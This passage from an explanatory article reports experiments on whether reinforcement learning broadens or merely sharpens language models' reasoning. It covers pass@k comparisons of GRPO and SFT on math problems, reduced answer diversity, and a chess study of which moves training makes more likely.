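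One problem asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within 3/5 of any corner, with distance measured by moving parallel to the edges. Each corner region has a volume of 0.036, so subtracting all eight leaves 0.712. But neighboring regions overlap slightly along the cube's 12 edges, and subtracting each overlap only once gives the correct volume of 0.716. The trained model identified the overlap in its working, but then expressed doubt and returned to the simpler calculation. It gave 0.712, written as a fraction, in 125 of 128 attempts.

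Giving the model the beginning of a correct solution seldom helped. Yang took correct solutions that the starting model had written for nine locked problems and had ProRL continue them from different points. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. It succeeded 2.3% of the time when given 2,048 tokens and 17.2% when given 4,096, although the typical solution was about 5,800 tokens long. Most of the successes at 4,096 tokens came from one problem, which ProRL solved every time, and it never solved five of the others. Yang concludes that the model is drawn towards the wrong answer throughout the solution, not only at the first step. Another possible explanation is that some of the starting model's solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so continuing them would not have helped much.

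### Training from one base model, up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four versions used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems. Three of these had a weak KL penalty and group sizes (G) of 4, 8 and 16, and the fourth had G = 4 and an even weaker penalty. The fifth version used SFT on the 1,405 of the 8,000 problems that came with written solutions.

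The test set had 3,000 other problems. Yang sampled 256 answers to each, then another 4,096 to each of the 700 hardest. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with a group size of 8 answers per problem, raised pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single answer, by 23 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it by 12. But SFT scored higher than GRPO on pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, when k was large.

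| Training | First k behind the base model | Difference in problems solved at k = 4,096 | 95% band for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 4 | 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, G = 4, weaker penalty | 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| SFT | never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO versions fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind to k = 4,096. The losses are small, and every GRPO band includes zero at k = 4,096. Only the version with G = 8 had a supported crossover. SFT's lead was supported at every k. However, the comparison with GRPO is uneven because SFT learned from solutions that GRPO never received. The SFT result resembles Yue and colleagues' finding for imitation of a stronger model.

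The runs were also too short to test part of the argument for longer training. With 128 questions per update, each training problem came up 1.6 times on average. Even with G = 16, the model made only about 26 attempts at each problem, so it would have found a solution to only about 10% of the problems it solves once in 256 attempts.

GRPO reduced the variety of answers more than SFT did. The base model gave 18 different final answers per problem on average, the SFT version about nine and the GRPO versions about four. One test question asked for the bound that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees for a probability. The base model found it once in 256 attempts and the SFT version 39 times. The GRPO versions never did, and more than 80% of their answers used a normal approximation instead.

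Yang attributes this to groups with no correct rollout, in which GRPO supposedly strengthens the most common wrong answer. That explanation is incomplete, because when every rollout in a group gets the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, so the reward must have acted through other questions. If the normal approximation gives the right answer to most questions of this kind, rewarding it on those questions will also make the model use it more often on the ones where it fails.

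### Which chess moves become more likely?

A chess program can check each move separately, which shows more clearly than a final answer where the probability goes. Shen and colleagues compared their fine-tuned chess models before and after reinforcement learning. For each position, they estimated the probability of every legal move by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. They then distinguished three kinds of change:

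| Change | Correct move before reinforcement learning | Afterwards | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a correct move | among the three most likely | more likely still | mostly on easy puzzles |
| Finding a neglected correct move | below 5% | among the three most likely | more often on harder puzzles |
| Strengthening a wrong move | outside the top three | still outside, while the favored wrong move gains | more often on harder puzzles |

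Shen and colleagues also tested whether training sharpens the models uniformly, which would raise all the probabilities to the same power. The best-fitting power increased during training, so the models became sharper on average. But the fit was only moderate, and the best power varied widely between positions. This agrees with the unequal outcomes that Yang found in mathematics.

A move that rises from below 5% may not be new in either of the stronger senses. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. However, a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right. If a solution takes three moves and each has a probability of 4%, the model finds the full solution about once in 15,600 attempts. Raising each probability to 50% brings the success rate to 12.5%. Training can therefore turn a solution the model almost never finds into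 a common one by strengthening moves it already played occasionally.

The models' reasoning also improved, mainly in breadth. They considered more alternatives and proposed better moves for both sides, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Shen and colleagues argue that pass@16 hardly rose in the larger models because the wrong moves that training made more likely on hard puzzles offset the correct ones it raised from below 5%.
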